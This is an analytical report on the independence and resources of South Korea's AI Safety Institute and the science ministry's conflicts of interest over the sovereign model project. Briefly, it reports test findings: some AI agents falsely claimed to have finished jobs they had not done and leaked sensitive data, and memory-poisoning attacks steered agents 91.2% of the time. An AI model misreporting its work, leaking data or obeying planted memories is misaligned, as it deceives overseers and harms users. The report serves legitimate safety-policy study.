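The clearest account of the institute's resources came from Lee Jeong-heon's office in September 2026, based on data from the ministry and the institute. 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, reported the main figures:

- The evaluation office had seven staff, of whom one worked on law and norms and six tested models.
- The institute used five servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run large AI models, and rented two of them from a private cloud company.
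- The institute's budget for 2026 was 8.9 billion won, or about 6 million dollars.

Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) also stressed how far the staff, budget and computing power fell short of those abroad. The six evaluators are only part of the Korea AI Safety Institute, whose *Organization* page also lists policy and research sections, so comparing them with the total staff of a foreign institute exaggerates the gap. But the six evaluators are the ones who test whether AI models help with hacking, give out dangerous biological information, or let users get around their safeguards.

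Lee's office said that this equipment could not adequately test models with trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Memory requirements support this claim. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory just to load, roughly what a server with eight high-end chips holds. Testing AI agents also requires running the model many times on long tasks. The limit matters most for models whose weights the institute downloads and runs itself, because the developer's machines do most of the computing for closed models.

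This is a lack of resources, which is different from a lack of independence. If the ministry gave the institute 60 evaluators, ETRI would still recruit and employ them. The Assembly could free the institute to report anything it found by making it a separate agency, but six evaluators would still be too few to find much.

Still, a shortage can lead to dependence. Six people have to choose which models to test, and it is difficult to put their own priorities ahead of a ministry request when the ministry's goodwill may help them get more staff. Kim has asked the government to build a test facility, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share. The request is sensible, since an agent that misbehaves there could not damage other systems, but it adds to what the institute needs from the government. If the institute cannot run a large model itself, it has to rely on the developer's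 equipment, where the developer may be able to watch the tests.

Lee argues that the institute's position under ETRI limits its ability to recruit specialists as well as its independence, and he wants the Act to give it its own budget and personnel powers. Without its own budget, the institute has to compete for money inside ETRI, where 8.9 billion won is a small item. ETRI's research budget was about 560 million dollars in 2023, roughly 90 times as much. Safety spending also has to compete inside the ministry, whose planned budget for 2027 is 9.43 trillion won. According to 박, more than 6 trillion of that is for AI performance and infrastructure, and less than 30 billion is for AI safety and trust. Some gap is to be expected, since data centres cost far more than testers. The problem is that the same ministry decides how much to request for each.

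The institute does badly on the test of budget and staff, but the low figures on their own are weak evidence of dependence, because many new agencies are small. A budget cut after an unwelcome report would be a better sign, but the institute has published too little for anyone to look for that pattern.

### Who sets the work

The institute's work comes partly from its own plans and partly from the ministry's. The ministry signed a cooperation agreement with Google DeepMind in April 2026 and another with Anthropic on 18 June. The institute does much of the safety work under these agreements, including testing Anthropic's models in Korean and trying to provoke the company's agents into harmful behaviour. On 12 November the ministry and the institute launched a group of 80 volunteers who report AI errors and risks. The institute checks the reports, uses them in its research and passes them on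 to the companies concerned. It also tests models for the ministry's sovereign model project.

Most of this is ordinary policy direction that a fully independent evaluator could accept. A government may reasonably decide that Korean-language safety or AI agents deserve attention. The danger is that it could instruct the institute about a particular model, for example to delay its test until after a launch, and the institute has little legal protection against such instructions. Lee's complaint, as 김 reported it, was about the institute's structure, and he did not point to a result that the ministry had changed.

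The institute has some freedom to choose partners. It signed the OpenAI agreement itself and studied AI agents jointly with Singapore's safety institute. Partnerships like these may protect it more than they appear to, because the ministry would have to persuade another government in order to suppress a result that a foreign institute had helped produce.

### Cooperation instead of compulsion

Kim has defended the institute's lack of regulatory power since its first day, when he called it a collaborative institution. The argument is that companies that do not fear a penalty are more willing to show evaluators their models and discuss weaknesses openly. He promised that the institute would not hinder Korean companies abroad, and the members of its consortium offered what they could contribute. In November 2026 he still said that testing should not add to companies' burdens and that specialist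 private firms should do part of it.

There is some evidence that this works. Kim said in his interview with 김 that the institute had taken part in tests before Kakao and the National Assembly put AI to use. Three of the world's leading developers have signed agreements to cooperate with the institute or the ministry. Companies might have refused such tests and agreements if they had expected the results to lead to fines.

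The approach is weak because companies decide how far to cooperate. Kim said the main task ahead was getting access to models before their release. Companies with safe models have the most reason to volunteer, so a voluntary system will tend to miss the models that most need testing. The OpenAI deal is mainly an agreement to share methods and benchmarks, which is much less than a right to examine unreleased models.

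The Basic Act does not fill the gap, because it gives the powers to obtain risk results and inspect documents to the ministry. If a company refuses to give the institute information, the institute's best option is to ask the ministry, so its weakness makes it more dependent on the body that promotes AI. An amendment to Article 12 could give the institute its own right of access. ITIF's proposal to let the institute test systems after release would be a step in that direction, although testing at that stage would be too late to prevent a dangerous launch.

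Kim's argument is convincing for young companies with little experience of safety testing, which need advice more than supervision. It is less convincing for large developers, which already have safety teams and can choose between evaluators in several countries. The Korean institute has to offer them something they cannot get elsewhere, such as good tests in Korean, or have a legal right to insist on testing.

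### From private results to publication

For its first year and a half, the institute published very little of what it found. In May 2026 it released a list of 42 Korean and foreign models it had tested between January 2025 and April 2026. The list named the models and the subjects of the tests but gave no scores. The main exception was Kakao's model Kanana, which the institute had tested with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and testing body.

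The policy changed on 15 June, when the institute published the detailed results of its joint study with Singapore on whether AI agents leak sensitive data while doing ordinary work. Even without malicious instructions, agents sometimes looked up, passed on or disclosed information they should have protected. Agents that did the task well were not necessarily careful with data. Some agents also claimed to have finished a job when they had not used the tools it required. The report identified the models only by letters, so buyers could not tell which ones to avoid.

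Four days later, 이 reported that the institute would gradually publish its evaluations. Kim said the institute planned to release as much as possible from future tests unless the company concerned refused, and that it might withhold some models' names if a company asked.

This is an improvement because outside researchers can check methods and numbers in ways they could not check a list of names. But the policy gives companies a veto, and the institute has a reason to respect it, since a company that feels badly treated can refuse access next time. The institute's lack of legal powers over developers therefore also weakens its control over what it publishes.

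People disagree about why the results stayed private for so long. People in the industry told 이 that the institute was probably reluctant to reveal the gap between the big foreign companies' models and Korean ones, including those of the ministry's sovereign model project. If they are right, the promotion mission had already affected safety work, perhaps without anyone giving an order. The institute may instead have had more innocent reasons, since test methods were new, companies expect confidentiality, and a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards can help attackers.

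The new policy does not settle the question, because Kim's exceptions concern companies and do not address the ministry's role. Where the ministry has paid for a model, it and the company share an interest in keeping a poor result quiet, and the company can refuse publication without the ministry having to ask. Publication also depends on Kim's own commitment, which whoever is director after November 2027 could abandon more easily than a requirement in the Act.

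## Testing the models that the ministry pays for

The science ministry's conflict of interest is clearest in the sovereign model project, which the Korean press calls Dokpamo. The ministry pays for the teams' computing power, runs the competition between them and decides which teams stay in. It also wants the project to produce a strong home-grown model. The safety institute, which depends on the ministry and ETRI for its money and staff, tests the models for safety.

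### Two rounds of selection

The project began in August 2025 with five teams. Two large companies, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, each led one, and LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage led the others. ETRI belonged to NC AI's team, which according to ETRI was training a model with 100 billion parameters, using data from the National Information Society Agency (NIA) and chips from another public agency. ETRI, which hosts the safety institute, was therefore competing in a contest whose entries the institute might have to test.

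The teams presented their first models in Seoul on 30 December 2025, at an event where Bae spoke, The Korea Times (2025) reported. Two weeks later the ministry cut two of the teams, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). NC AI fell short on benchmarks, and Naver Cloud failed the project's test of "independence" from foreign technology. The dispute was about the weights of Naver Cloud's encoder, the component that turns input into numbers a model can process, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026).

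The ministry had planned to drop only one team, so it held another selection, and a start-up called Motif Technologies joined. DigitalToday reported that Bae defended the cuts on Facebook, saying he sympathised with critics who found the rules too strict but that the standards for a national AI champion had to be clear. The ministry had removed one of the country's best-known AI developers and a team that included a laboratory under its own oversight, which is some evidence that it will enforce a rule against firms it supports when the rule matters to it.

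The second round ended on 18 August 2026. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, announced that Motif was out and the other three teams would continue. The ministry had spread 100 points over five evaluations. It commissioned the largest benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a private firm that ranks AI models worldwide, according to the news site inews24. NIA ran a second benchmark. Ten outside experts, 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public awarded the remaining points. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gave the results:

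| Evaluation | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| NIA benchmark | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Outside experts | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Start-up heads | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Members of the public | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

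### How much safety counted

Safety counted for very little in these scores. The Artificial Analysis index combines nine tests, covering areas such as coding, science questions, banking tasks and factual accuracy. None checks whether a model will help someone build a weapon. The experts marked each team's strategy, achievements, plans and likely contribution to Korean AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Selects Upstage, SK Telecom, and LG AI* (2026), they praised Upstage for planning to put its model into the web portal Daum, SK Telecom for its model's Korean-language ability and commercial use, and LG for its work on AI agents, none of which concerns safety.

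That leaves the NIA benchmark, where "safety" and "social safety" were two of eight areas. If all eight counted equally, those two were worth 3.75 points out of 100. The weights probably differed somewhat, because Upstage had the highest raw total on the benchmark but SK Telecom got the most points for it. With equal weights, LG, which finished 3.2 points ahead of Motif, would have had to score close to zero in both safety areas to lose its place. Motif could not have overtaken LG by being safer, because even full marks on the whole NIA benchmark would have left it with 68.1 points, behind LG's 69.0.

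The rules set a minimum standard for home-grown technology, which Naver Cloud had failed in January, but the published criteria set no minimum for safety. A possible exception is the experts' check on independence, which covered ethics as well as technology and policy, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). There is no public record of what the ethical part covered or whether any team came close to failing it.

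Kim (2026) reports in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation* that the ministry also consulted the teams on the criteria several times before each round and said that none objected to the final version. Consultation is sensible in a contest whose targets change every six months, but it also means that companies that might fail a minimum safety standard could object to it before it was adopted.

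The Basic Act probably does not fill the gap. Its duties for the largest models begin at 10^26 training operations, and the ministry planned to give each remaining team about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the second half of 2026. One B200 performs roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used in training, so a thousand running continuously for six months would perform about 4 × 10^25, less than half the threshold. Teams can add their own chips, but the developer of a model trained only with this support would not have to assess the model's risks and report them to the minister. The ministry could therefore most easily require a safety test through its funding conditions.

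### The institute's evaluation

The safety institute carried out a safety evaluation for the project. Its director told 김 about it in November 2026, listing it among the institute's achievements. The public record contains almost nothing else about the evaluation.

No public record identifies who requested the evaluation. The ministry is the most likely candidate, since it runs the project and oversees the institute's host, but the institute could also have proposed the work.

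The institute's web page *AI Safety Assessment* lists risks that the institute thinks need managing at national level, including models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that could get around human oversight. No public record shows whether the institute checked the sovereign models for these risks, or how many of those models it tested.

The ministry said in August that the institute had not evaluated any of its 42 listed models before release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). LG had put its first-round model, K-EXAONE, on a public website for sharing AI models early in the year. If the institute had tested that model by August, it did so after anyone could download it. The institute may instead have tested the second-round models, or done its testing after the August results. In either case, there is no sign that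 the ministry had a safety report from the institute when it chose which teams to keep.

Models that the ministry pays for should be easier to test before release than other models. Money Today noted that Korea has no legal channel through which the government can inspect a model in advance. The ministry does not need one for the models it funds, because it could make early access a condition of the grant.

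The published criteria assigned no points to the institute's findings, and the ministry gave other reasons for all three eliminations. A poor result could still have influenced the experts informally, but no public record suggests that it did.

No results of this evaluation are public. Most of what buyers can read about K-EXAONE's safety comes from its developer, LG AI Research. The *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) includes safety among eight categories of test results. According to DigitalToday, the company also said that its in-house ethics committee had verified the model. These checks may be thorough, but LG decides what to test and what to publish.

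The government has published a full evaluation of a Korean model from outside the project. In December 2025 the ministry announced that Kakao's Kanana had scored higher on safety than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both foreign models dated from 2024, so this was not a hard comparison. Publishing one favourable result also doesn't show that the government would publish an unfavourable one. The ministry has pointed out that few governments publish safety results for commercial models. That is a fair defence of not publishing in general, but a weaker one for models that taxpayers have helped to fund.

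The institute does publish bad news. In October 2026 it reported that none of seven language models it had tested as agents could fully withstand outside attacks. When attackers planted false information in an agent's long-term memory, they got the behaviour they wanted 91.2% of the time on average, according to Edaily's *AI 해킹 막을 모델 없다…잘못된 정보 심자 91.2%가 공격자 뜻대로* (2026). This average is a useful warning about the technology, but a ministry choosing between three teams would need the result for each model.

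### Nine days in August

The ministry's handling of the performance scores gives some idea of how it might handle safety scores. On 18 August it announced the three surviving teams without saying who had led in any category. It explained that after the first round, the top firms had gained more recognition than their scores deserved, while the others risked being stigmatized. Critics replied that a publicly funded project should be open about its results, and on 20 August the ministry released the leader and top score in each category. On 27 August Motif asked for the full scores, the other teams agreed, and the ministry published them that night.

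The ministry therefore gave way quickly, and the final disclosure was detailed. But a safety evaluation would lack the conditions that encouraged this disclosure. Artificial Analysis had published its own scores on 13 August, so it was already public that the team the ministry was dropping had done best on the global benchmark. Motif also had strong reason to want the details released. A company with a poor safety result would want it withheld, and its competitors could not ask about a result they had never heard of. The ministry's stated wish to spare companies harm would then favour withholding the result, and there would be no outside ranking to contradict the ministry.

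When people accused a team of training its model to do well on the benchmark, the ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and the firm found no evidence of it, Ryu said in Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?* (2026). The ministry could commission an outside check on safety in the same way.

### 224 to 1

박 reported that the ministry's 2027 budget proposal would give 6.149 trillion won, or 65% of the total, to AI performance and infrastructure (model development, computing and data). Safety and trust would get 27.4 billion won, or 0.3%, for safety testing, red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), the response to deepfakes, and work on ethics and impact assessment.

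In 2027, the ministry would spend 224 times as much on performance and infrastructure as on safety and trust. The ratio was 36 to 1 in 2024, and in 2023 the ministry had no spending classed as safety and trust. The ratio has worsened even though safety spending has grown. In 2027, safety spending would rise by about 36%, while performance and infrastructure spending would rise by 116%. Those rates imply a ratio of about 141 to 1 in 2026.

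Much of the jump comes from the plan's purchase of servers with graphics chips for 3.85 trillion won, 140 times the whole safety and trust budget. Without those servers, the ratio would be about 84 to 1, still more than double the 2024 figure. To restore the 2024 ratio with the servers included, the ministry would have to spend about 171 billion won on safety, six times what it proposed.

The increases show the ministry's priorities more clearly than the totals do. The ministry proposed roughly 3.3 trillion won of new money for performance and infrastructure and about 7 billion won for safety, or some 450 won for every extra won on safety. It valued its latest chip support for the sovereign model project at 40 billion won for each of the three teams, so one team's support is worth more than the ministry's entire planned spending on safety and trust in 2027.

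Bae wants to spend even more. He said in July that a model to match Anthropic's Mythos would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, at a hardware cost of roughly 3.5 trillion won, and that his ministry was trying to persuade the rest of the government (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*).

None of this shows that the ministry spends too little on safety. Testing a model costs far less than building it, so a country that built very large models could test them well at a ratio of 100 to 1. Nobody has set out what a sensible ratio would be. The ratio also doesn't measure interference, since a generous budget can come with conditions and a small one can come without any.

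The categories are also rough. Lee Ju-hee, the lawmaker who obtained the figures, was arguing for more safety spending, and some projects could fit in either category. For example, Bae plans a model that finds security weaknesses in public systems, which is both a new AI model and a safety measure. Developers also use some of their state-funded computing time to make their models safer, and that counts as performance. Sorting the projects differently might change the ratio a good deal, but restoring the 2024 ratio would require moving about 140 billion won from performance to safety, which is five times the whole safety and trust budget. Relabelling alone is therefore unlikely to reverse the trend since then.

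### Former employers

Two of the officials with the most influence over the project used to work for companies that entered it. Bae ran LG AI Research before he became minister in July 2025. Ha Jung-woo, the standing vice-chair of the presidential council since August 2026, once headed Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center, according to *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026). Such careers are unsurprising, because a government that wants leaders who have built large models will often have to hire them from the few companies that build them.

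Korea's conflict of interest law for public officials, in force since May 2022, also covers ministers. An official whose duties affect a company that employed them in the two years before their appointment must report the link in writing and ask to step aside. The duties covered include awarding public funds. A minister has no superior inside the ministry, so a minister's report goes to the ministry's conflict of interest officer, who is a subordinate. The Basic Act has a separate article on recusal for members of the presidential council.

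No public record shows whether Bae reported his link to LG or stepped aside from decisions about its team. Ryu announced the results of both rounds, which would fit a recusal, but a vice minister might well do that anyway. Bae also publicly defended the first-round cuts himself. The ministry's published defences of the scoring cover the criteria and the panels but not the minister's former job. There is no published allegation that he intervened for LG.

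The scores give little support to such a suspicion. LG came first in the first round and only third in the second. The outside experts gave LG their highest mark, but it was just 0.2 points above SK Telecom's. Motif would still have come last if the ministry had ignored the experts' marks.

Without the two panels of users who tried the models, Motif would have finished second and LG last. The ministry checked the members of both panels for conflicts of interest. Motif objected that users who know which company made a model may be swayed by a famous name. The ministry could fix this by hiding the names, which would be worth doing regardless of who the minister was.

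Ha's case looks different because the ministry eliminated his former employer, Naver Cloud, in January 2026, while he was the president's AI secretary. He later ran unsuccessfully for parliament that year. His new position matters more for the project's future. He said on 31 August that the project needed a review and that experts on the council could help to improve it. Ryu had already said that a third round would take place in the second half of 2026 and a new format would begin in 2027.

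The people who design that format may have to decide whether teams the ministry has cut, including Naver Cloud, can compete again. They could also decide whether a bad safety result disqualifies a model. Bae and Ha could remove much of the doubt by publishing which of these decisions, if any, they will leave to others.

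## The minister as deputy prime minister, and the presidential council

The science minister has been one of South Korea's two deputy prime ministers since 1 October 2025. The rank gives him some authority over ministries and agencies that might object to how he promotes AI. The presidential council is the most obvious potential check on him.

### The 2025 reorganisation

Lee Jae-myung became president in June 2025, after the impeachment and removal of Yoon Suk Yeol. His government announced a reorganisation of the ministries on 7 September. The National Assembly passed the amended Government Organization Act on 26 September, the cabinet approved it on 30 September, and it took effect on 1 October, according to Statistics Korea (2025), whose own status the law raised.

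Previously, the deputy prime ministers were the finance minister, for economic policy, and the education minister, for social policy. The new law took the rank from the education minister and gave it to the science minister. The government wanted to make AI a main source of growth, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister for Science and Technology Reinstated After 17 Years* (2025), and Lee had said that AI "will determine the fate of the nation". The change also matched a campaign promise to speed up state leadership in AI, according to MLex's *South Korea's science ministry upgraded to lead government AI policy* (2025). Neither report lists safety among the reasons.

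The ministry also expanded its AI unit into an AI Policy Office and created a post for cooperation on science and AI policy that reports directly to the deputy prime minister. According to The Asia Business Daily's *In Line with the Lee Jaemyung Administration's AI Strategy* (2025), some officials wanted "AI" in the minister's title, arguing that the rank of deputy prime minister had been restored largely because of AI.

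On the day the cabinet approved the law, the ministry launched six task forces with about 40 private experts. Shin & Kim's *과기정통부, 「AI 핵심 프로젝트 TF」 발대식 개최* (2025) lists their subjects: AI services for the public, scientific research, AI in government, the industrial and start-up ecosystem, talent, and infrastructure. The projects that the ministry chose to mark its promotion were all about building and using AI. None focused on safety, though the ministry already had a division for AI safety and trust.

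### The deputy prime minister of 2004

The science minister had also been a deputy prime minister under Roh Moo-hyun, whose government raised the post to that rank in 2004. The arrangement worked well for a while. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Elevation Alone Is Not Enough*, officials joked that the meetings of ministers held by Oh Myung, then the science minister, had the best attendance in government. The ministry also gained an innovation office to allocate research money across all ministries.

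But the finance ministry still set a spending ceiling for each ministry in advance, and the innovation office's head often came from the finance ministry. The deputy prime minister could argue about how to divide the money but had much less say over the total. In 2008 Lee Myung-bak's government merged the science ministry with the education ministry and abolished the rank.

The Hwang Woo-suk scandal of 2005 also weakened the system. The government had supported Hwang, a stem-cell researcher, as a national star, and television journalists and other scientists exposed his faked results. Although this is one case from a different field, it is a Korean example of a science ministry at this rank backing a favored researcher and outsiders finding the problem.

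When the post regained the rank of deputy prime minister, critics warned that the change might be in name only unless the minister gained real control over budgets. If they are right, the reorganisation adds less to the minister's power over other bodies than the title suggests.

### Meetings, disputes and money

The rank's most visible effect is that Bae can call other ministers together. He chairs a meeting of ministers on science and technology, which an earlier government revived in 2018 and Yoon's government stopped holding. The meeting discusses major policies, long-term plans and issues that need agreement between ministries, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *An Overview of Science and Technology Policy under South Korea's New Administration* (2026). Its members include the ministers for finance, education, foreign affairs, defence, industry and labour, and the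 heads of the financial regulator and the privacy commission.

The meeting has been held about once a month since Bae gained the rank, and he chaired the 13th on 30 September 2026 (이, 2026, *배경훈 부총리, 제13회 과학기술관계장관회의 주재*). The prime minister also holds a smaller meeting whose core members are the two deputy prime ministers, with others joining depending on the subject. Bae can therefore take part in early discussion of many issues that an ordinary minister, or the head of a commission, would hear about later.

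The rank also helps the ministry in disputes. According to MLex's summary of the ministry's announcement, the ministry has authority to direct other government bodies on AI policy. Under Korean law, a deputy prime minister coordinates other ministries on the prime minister's orders, which is a weaker power than commanding them. A minister who loses a dispute can still appeal to the prime minister or the president, but doing so uses political capital, and most disagreements between ministries are too small to justify it.

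In data policy, for example, under the action plan for 2026 to 2028 the science ministry is to build a single platform for locating public and private data, choose which existing platforms should connect to it, and propose a law making the connection compulsory. The other ministries are simply to follow. The plan also puts the science ministry, "as deputy prime minister", at the centre of a group that will redesign how the government manages AI and data.

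The effect of the minister's new rank on the budget is harder to judge. Government research spending rose by 19.9% to 35.5 trillion won in 2026, and the AI part more than doubled to 2.4 trillion won, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency. The government had settled most of this before Bae gained the rank, so the increase owes more to the president's priorities. The 2025 law also moved the power to draw up the budget from the finance ministry to a new Ministry of Planning and Budget under the prime minister, so Bae still faces the obstacle that hampered the deputy prime ministers of the 2000s, another ministry's control of the budget.

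Bae has had to negotiate. In July 2026, while his ministry was still arguing for a frontier model, he said that "nothing has been decided yet", Lee reported. The 2027 budget proposal then set aside slightly more for servers with graphics chips than he had estimated the model's hardware would cost. It is unclear how much of that is for the frontier model, but the ministry seems to have at least partly succeeded. Safety spending remained tiny by comparison, so any influence his rank gave him over the budget has so far mostly benefited AI promotion.

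### Bodies that can disagree with the ministry

At least three public bodies outside the ministry have their own reasons to object to how it handles AI: the privacy commission, the Human Rights Commission and the Fair Trade Commission (the competition authority). Each has powers under its own statute, and the reorganisation left those powers in place.

| Body | Place in the government | Powers over companies | Role when a ministry drafts rules | Seat at Bae's ministers' meeting |
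|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy commission | Under the prime minister | Investigates, issues orders and fines | Assesses the effect on personal data | Yes |
| Fair Trade Commission | Under the prime minister | Investigates, issues orders and fines | Must be consulted on limits to competition | No |
| Human Rights Commission | Independent | Investigates complaints and makes recommendations | Gives opinions on the effect on human rights | No |

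A deputy prime minister cannot tell any of these bodies how to decide a case. The prime minister's general power to direct agencies does not extend to the privacy commission's investigations, so a deputy acting on the prime minister's orders cannot direct them either. If the commission suspected that a team in the sovereign model project had unlawfully trained its model on personal data, it could open an investigation and fine the company without asking Bae. He could complain in a meeting, which would embarrass the commission's chair, but the fine would stand unless a court overturned it.

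Bae has much more influence over the rules the commission applies. The action plan calls for changing the law so that developers can use original personal data and copyrighted works to train AI "safely and freely", without infringing rights or facing legal uncertainty. For copyrighted works with no existing market, it proposes letting developers use the work first and pay later unless the owner has opted out. Privacy regulators might well support some version of these changes. But if the law changes, the commission has to apply the new law, however independent it is.

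Under the plan, the privacy commission, the science ministry, the intelligence service and two other agencies are also to work out incentives for organisations that let outsiders search their systems for security weaknesses. One suggestion is a lower fine after a security incident. There is a sensible case for this, since according to the plan, organisations report only some hacking incidents, and fear of fines is a major reason. However, fines are the commission's strongest enforcement tool, and it is to discuss their size with a ministry that wants the same companies to grow.

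A seat at Bae's meeting lets the commission's chair object before a policy becomes hard to change, but the person running the meeting is also the one with the most interest in the policy. The commission's chair is not a full member of the cabinet and has no vote there. The competition authority and the Human Rights Commission avoid this pressure but may learn about a plan late. This is partly offset by their formal role in drafting rules, since a ministry has to consult them at some point.

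The Human Rights Commission is in the weakest position because it can only make recommendations. A government body that rejects one has to explain why, but the explanation is useful mainly if someone reads it. Other ministers are less likely to side with the commission against the ministry now that its minister is also a deputy prime minister responsible for coordinating AI policy.

The safety institute has none of these bodies' protections and no formal right to comment on draft rules. If it disagrees with the ministry, it would have to find someone with enough standing to contradict a deputy prime minister, and the institute itself ultimately reports to him.

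### "Speed responsibility"

Bae set out his view of how speed and safety fit together in a social media post on 16 September 2026. Four days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed adjusting the pace of frontier AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then agreed with the general direction, according to *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"* (안, 2026).

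In the title of his post, Bae wrote that AI needs "speed responsibility" rather than "speed control". He accepted that some concerns were serious, including the investment race between leading companies and the unpredictable risks of high-impact AI. He then argued that a country with near-human-level general AI would gain an advantage over others in technology, industry, economic strength and security. He wrote that a leader that slows down is in a different position from a country that has to catch up and create new markets at the same time, and that Korea could not risk slowing down now. He added that safety measures, the brakes in his comparison with a car, had to speed up too.

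The argument about catching up is reasonable for the most dangerous capabilities. If Korean models trail the best American and Chinese ones, a pause in Korea alone would do little to reduce the danger, because anyone who wanted a dangerous capability could look for it elsewhere. The argument is much weaker for ordinary harms. Korea's position in the AI race is no reason to ignore a hiring tool that discriminates against women, because the tool does the same harm however advanced its developer is.

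Bae did not say what would make him brake. He promised to continue preparations for the Basic Act, the sovereign model project, a free AI service for all citizens, a model specialised in security, and a frontier model. Of these, only the Basic Act is clearly a brake, and the ministry was not enforcing most of it at the time. 박 read the post as a formal statement by the official responsible for carrying out AI policy that development would accelerate.

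### A stronger voice or a higher obstacle

On an optimistic reading, the minister's promotion to deputy prime minister gives AI safety a stronger voice in the cabinet. Other ministries are responsible for hospitals, schools, weapons and roads, and the defence ministry could ignore an ordinary minister who asked it to test its AI systems more carefully. A deputy prime minister can put the question on an agenda and ask for an answer. The ministry is preparing a national safety master plan, which will need this kind of authority if it is to cover more than the ministry's own work.

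Bae also hears arguments for stricter rules. At a strategy meeting that he opened on 25 November 2026, Yoon Hye-sun, a law professor at Hanyang University, proposed licences for people who research and develop AI and liability insurance for AI that acts on its own, according to 안 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 써본 배경훈 "美 AI 서비스와 경쟁할 수 있겠다"*. However, the public record so far has no example of Bae using the ministers' meeting to impose a safety measure that another minister opposed.

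On the pessimistic reading, the law raised the promoter above the people who should check him. Bae's first year as deputy prime minister gives this reading more support, because his requests to the rest of the government that became public were mostly for money and looser rules. At a press conference in July 2026, for example, he called for deregulation to help companies share data for robots and other physical AI, and wanted the system ready within a year (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 확보 못하면 글로벌 기업에 종속...피지컬AI 3년 내 성과"*).

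Both readings can be right, because they apply to different disputes. When a safety measure, such as testing AI used in hospitals or the army, mainly burdens another ministry and does not affect Bae's own programmes, his rank helps to get it adopted. When the measure would delay a model that his ministry pays for, the same rank makes it harder for anyone to insist on it. The second kind of dispute is the one that matters for independence, because an outside body most needs protection when its demands threaten the deputy prime minister's own programmes.

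### The presidential council's members and powers

The council can in principle overrule Bae, since the president chairs it. A presidential decree of 4 September 2025 created it from the National AI Committee, which had mostly given advice. Shin & Kim's *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025) compares the two:

- The council has 50 members instead of 45, with the ministers for defence, health, the environment, labour and small business among the additions.
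- It has three vice-chairs instead of one, and the vice-chair from outside the government now works full-time.
- It can set the long-term national strategy for AI, settle differences between ministries over policies and projects, and check whether they have carried out their tasks.
- A new group of chief AI officers, made up of vice ministers and deputy mayors, supports it.

The council has real powers over the science ministry. The health and labour ministers can raise AI's effects on patients and workers with the president present, and the council can ask why a promised safety measure is late.

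But the two deputy prime ministers are vice-chairs of the council, so Bae helps to lead the body that approves his plan. Ha Jung-woo has been the full-time vice-chair since August 2026. Like Bae, he used to work for a company that entered the sovereign model project. Nam reported that at his first press conference Ha promised quick decisions and said the council would "remove obstacles facing the industry", such as the approvals that companies need to build data centres. Ha also argued that Korea must keep the ability to build frontier models, because the United States had put export controls on one of Anthropic's models in June.

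The full council also meets rarely. Its third plenary session, on 6 November 2026, was the first in more than eight months, according to *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”* (조, 2026). Ha presided over that session. The council held three plenaries in its first 14 months, while Bae's ministers' meeting was taking place almost once a month. Smaller groups do much of the council's work between plenaries, and they held more than 100 meetings in its first three months. Even so, other ministers most often discuss AI with each other at the meeting Bae chairs.

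### The action plan for 2026 to 2028

The action plan shows what the council expects of the ministry. The council (국가인공지능전략위원회) says it drew up the plan between September and November 2025, then presented the draft to 330 organisations and took public comments.

The 99 tasks contain 326 recommendations, each with a responsible ministry and a deadline. The science ministry leads on 121 of them, or 37%, followed by the education ministry with 32 and the industry ministry with 31. The council assigned itself nine. Ministries had to complete 81 recommendations by the end of March 2026, only weeks after the final version came out, and another 185 by the end of the year.

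The deadlines let the council hold the ministry to account, but mostly for delay. The council can check whether the ministry has bought 50,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, but it will not notice whether a grant went to a company whose model failed a safety test unless the plan made that check a task.

The plan does contain safety work, much of it under the heading of security. By the end of 2026, the ministry is to set up regular checks on home-grown AI models and, with the privacy commission, prepare measures against AI agents that malfunction, misuse their access or leak personal data. By the middle of 2027, the intelligence service is to build a system for attacking public-sector AI to find safety and privacy faults. It is also to work with other agencies on the risk that AI helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. By the end of 2027, the privacy commission is to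 develop checks on high-impact AI that learns from personal data.

These tasks are useful, and the ministry does not control all of them because the privacy commission and the intelligence service handle some. But the regular checks on home-grown models put the ministry in charge of examining models it funds.

The plan asks the ministry to establish a national superintelligence institute by the end of 2026 to develop general AI and other technologies that could change the balance of power between countries. The preparations are to include money, top researchers, new legislation and a guarantee of independence, which is meant to protect long-term research from short-term government projects. The case for independence applies at least as well to an institute that has to report unwelcome test results, yet the safety institute remains a unit of ETRI.

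### Putting the Basic Act first

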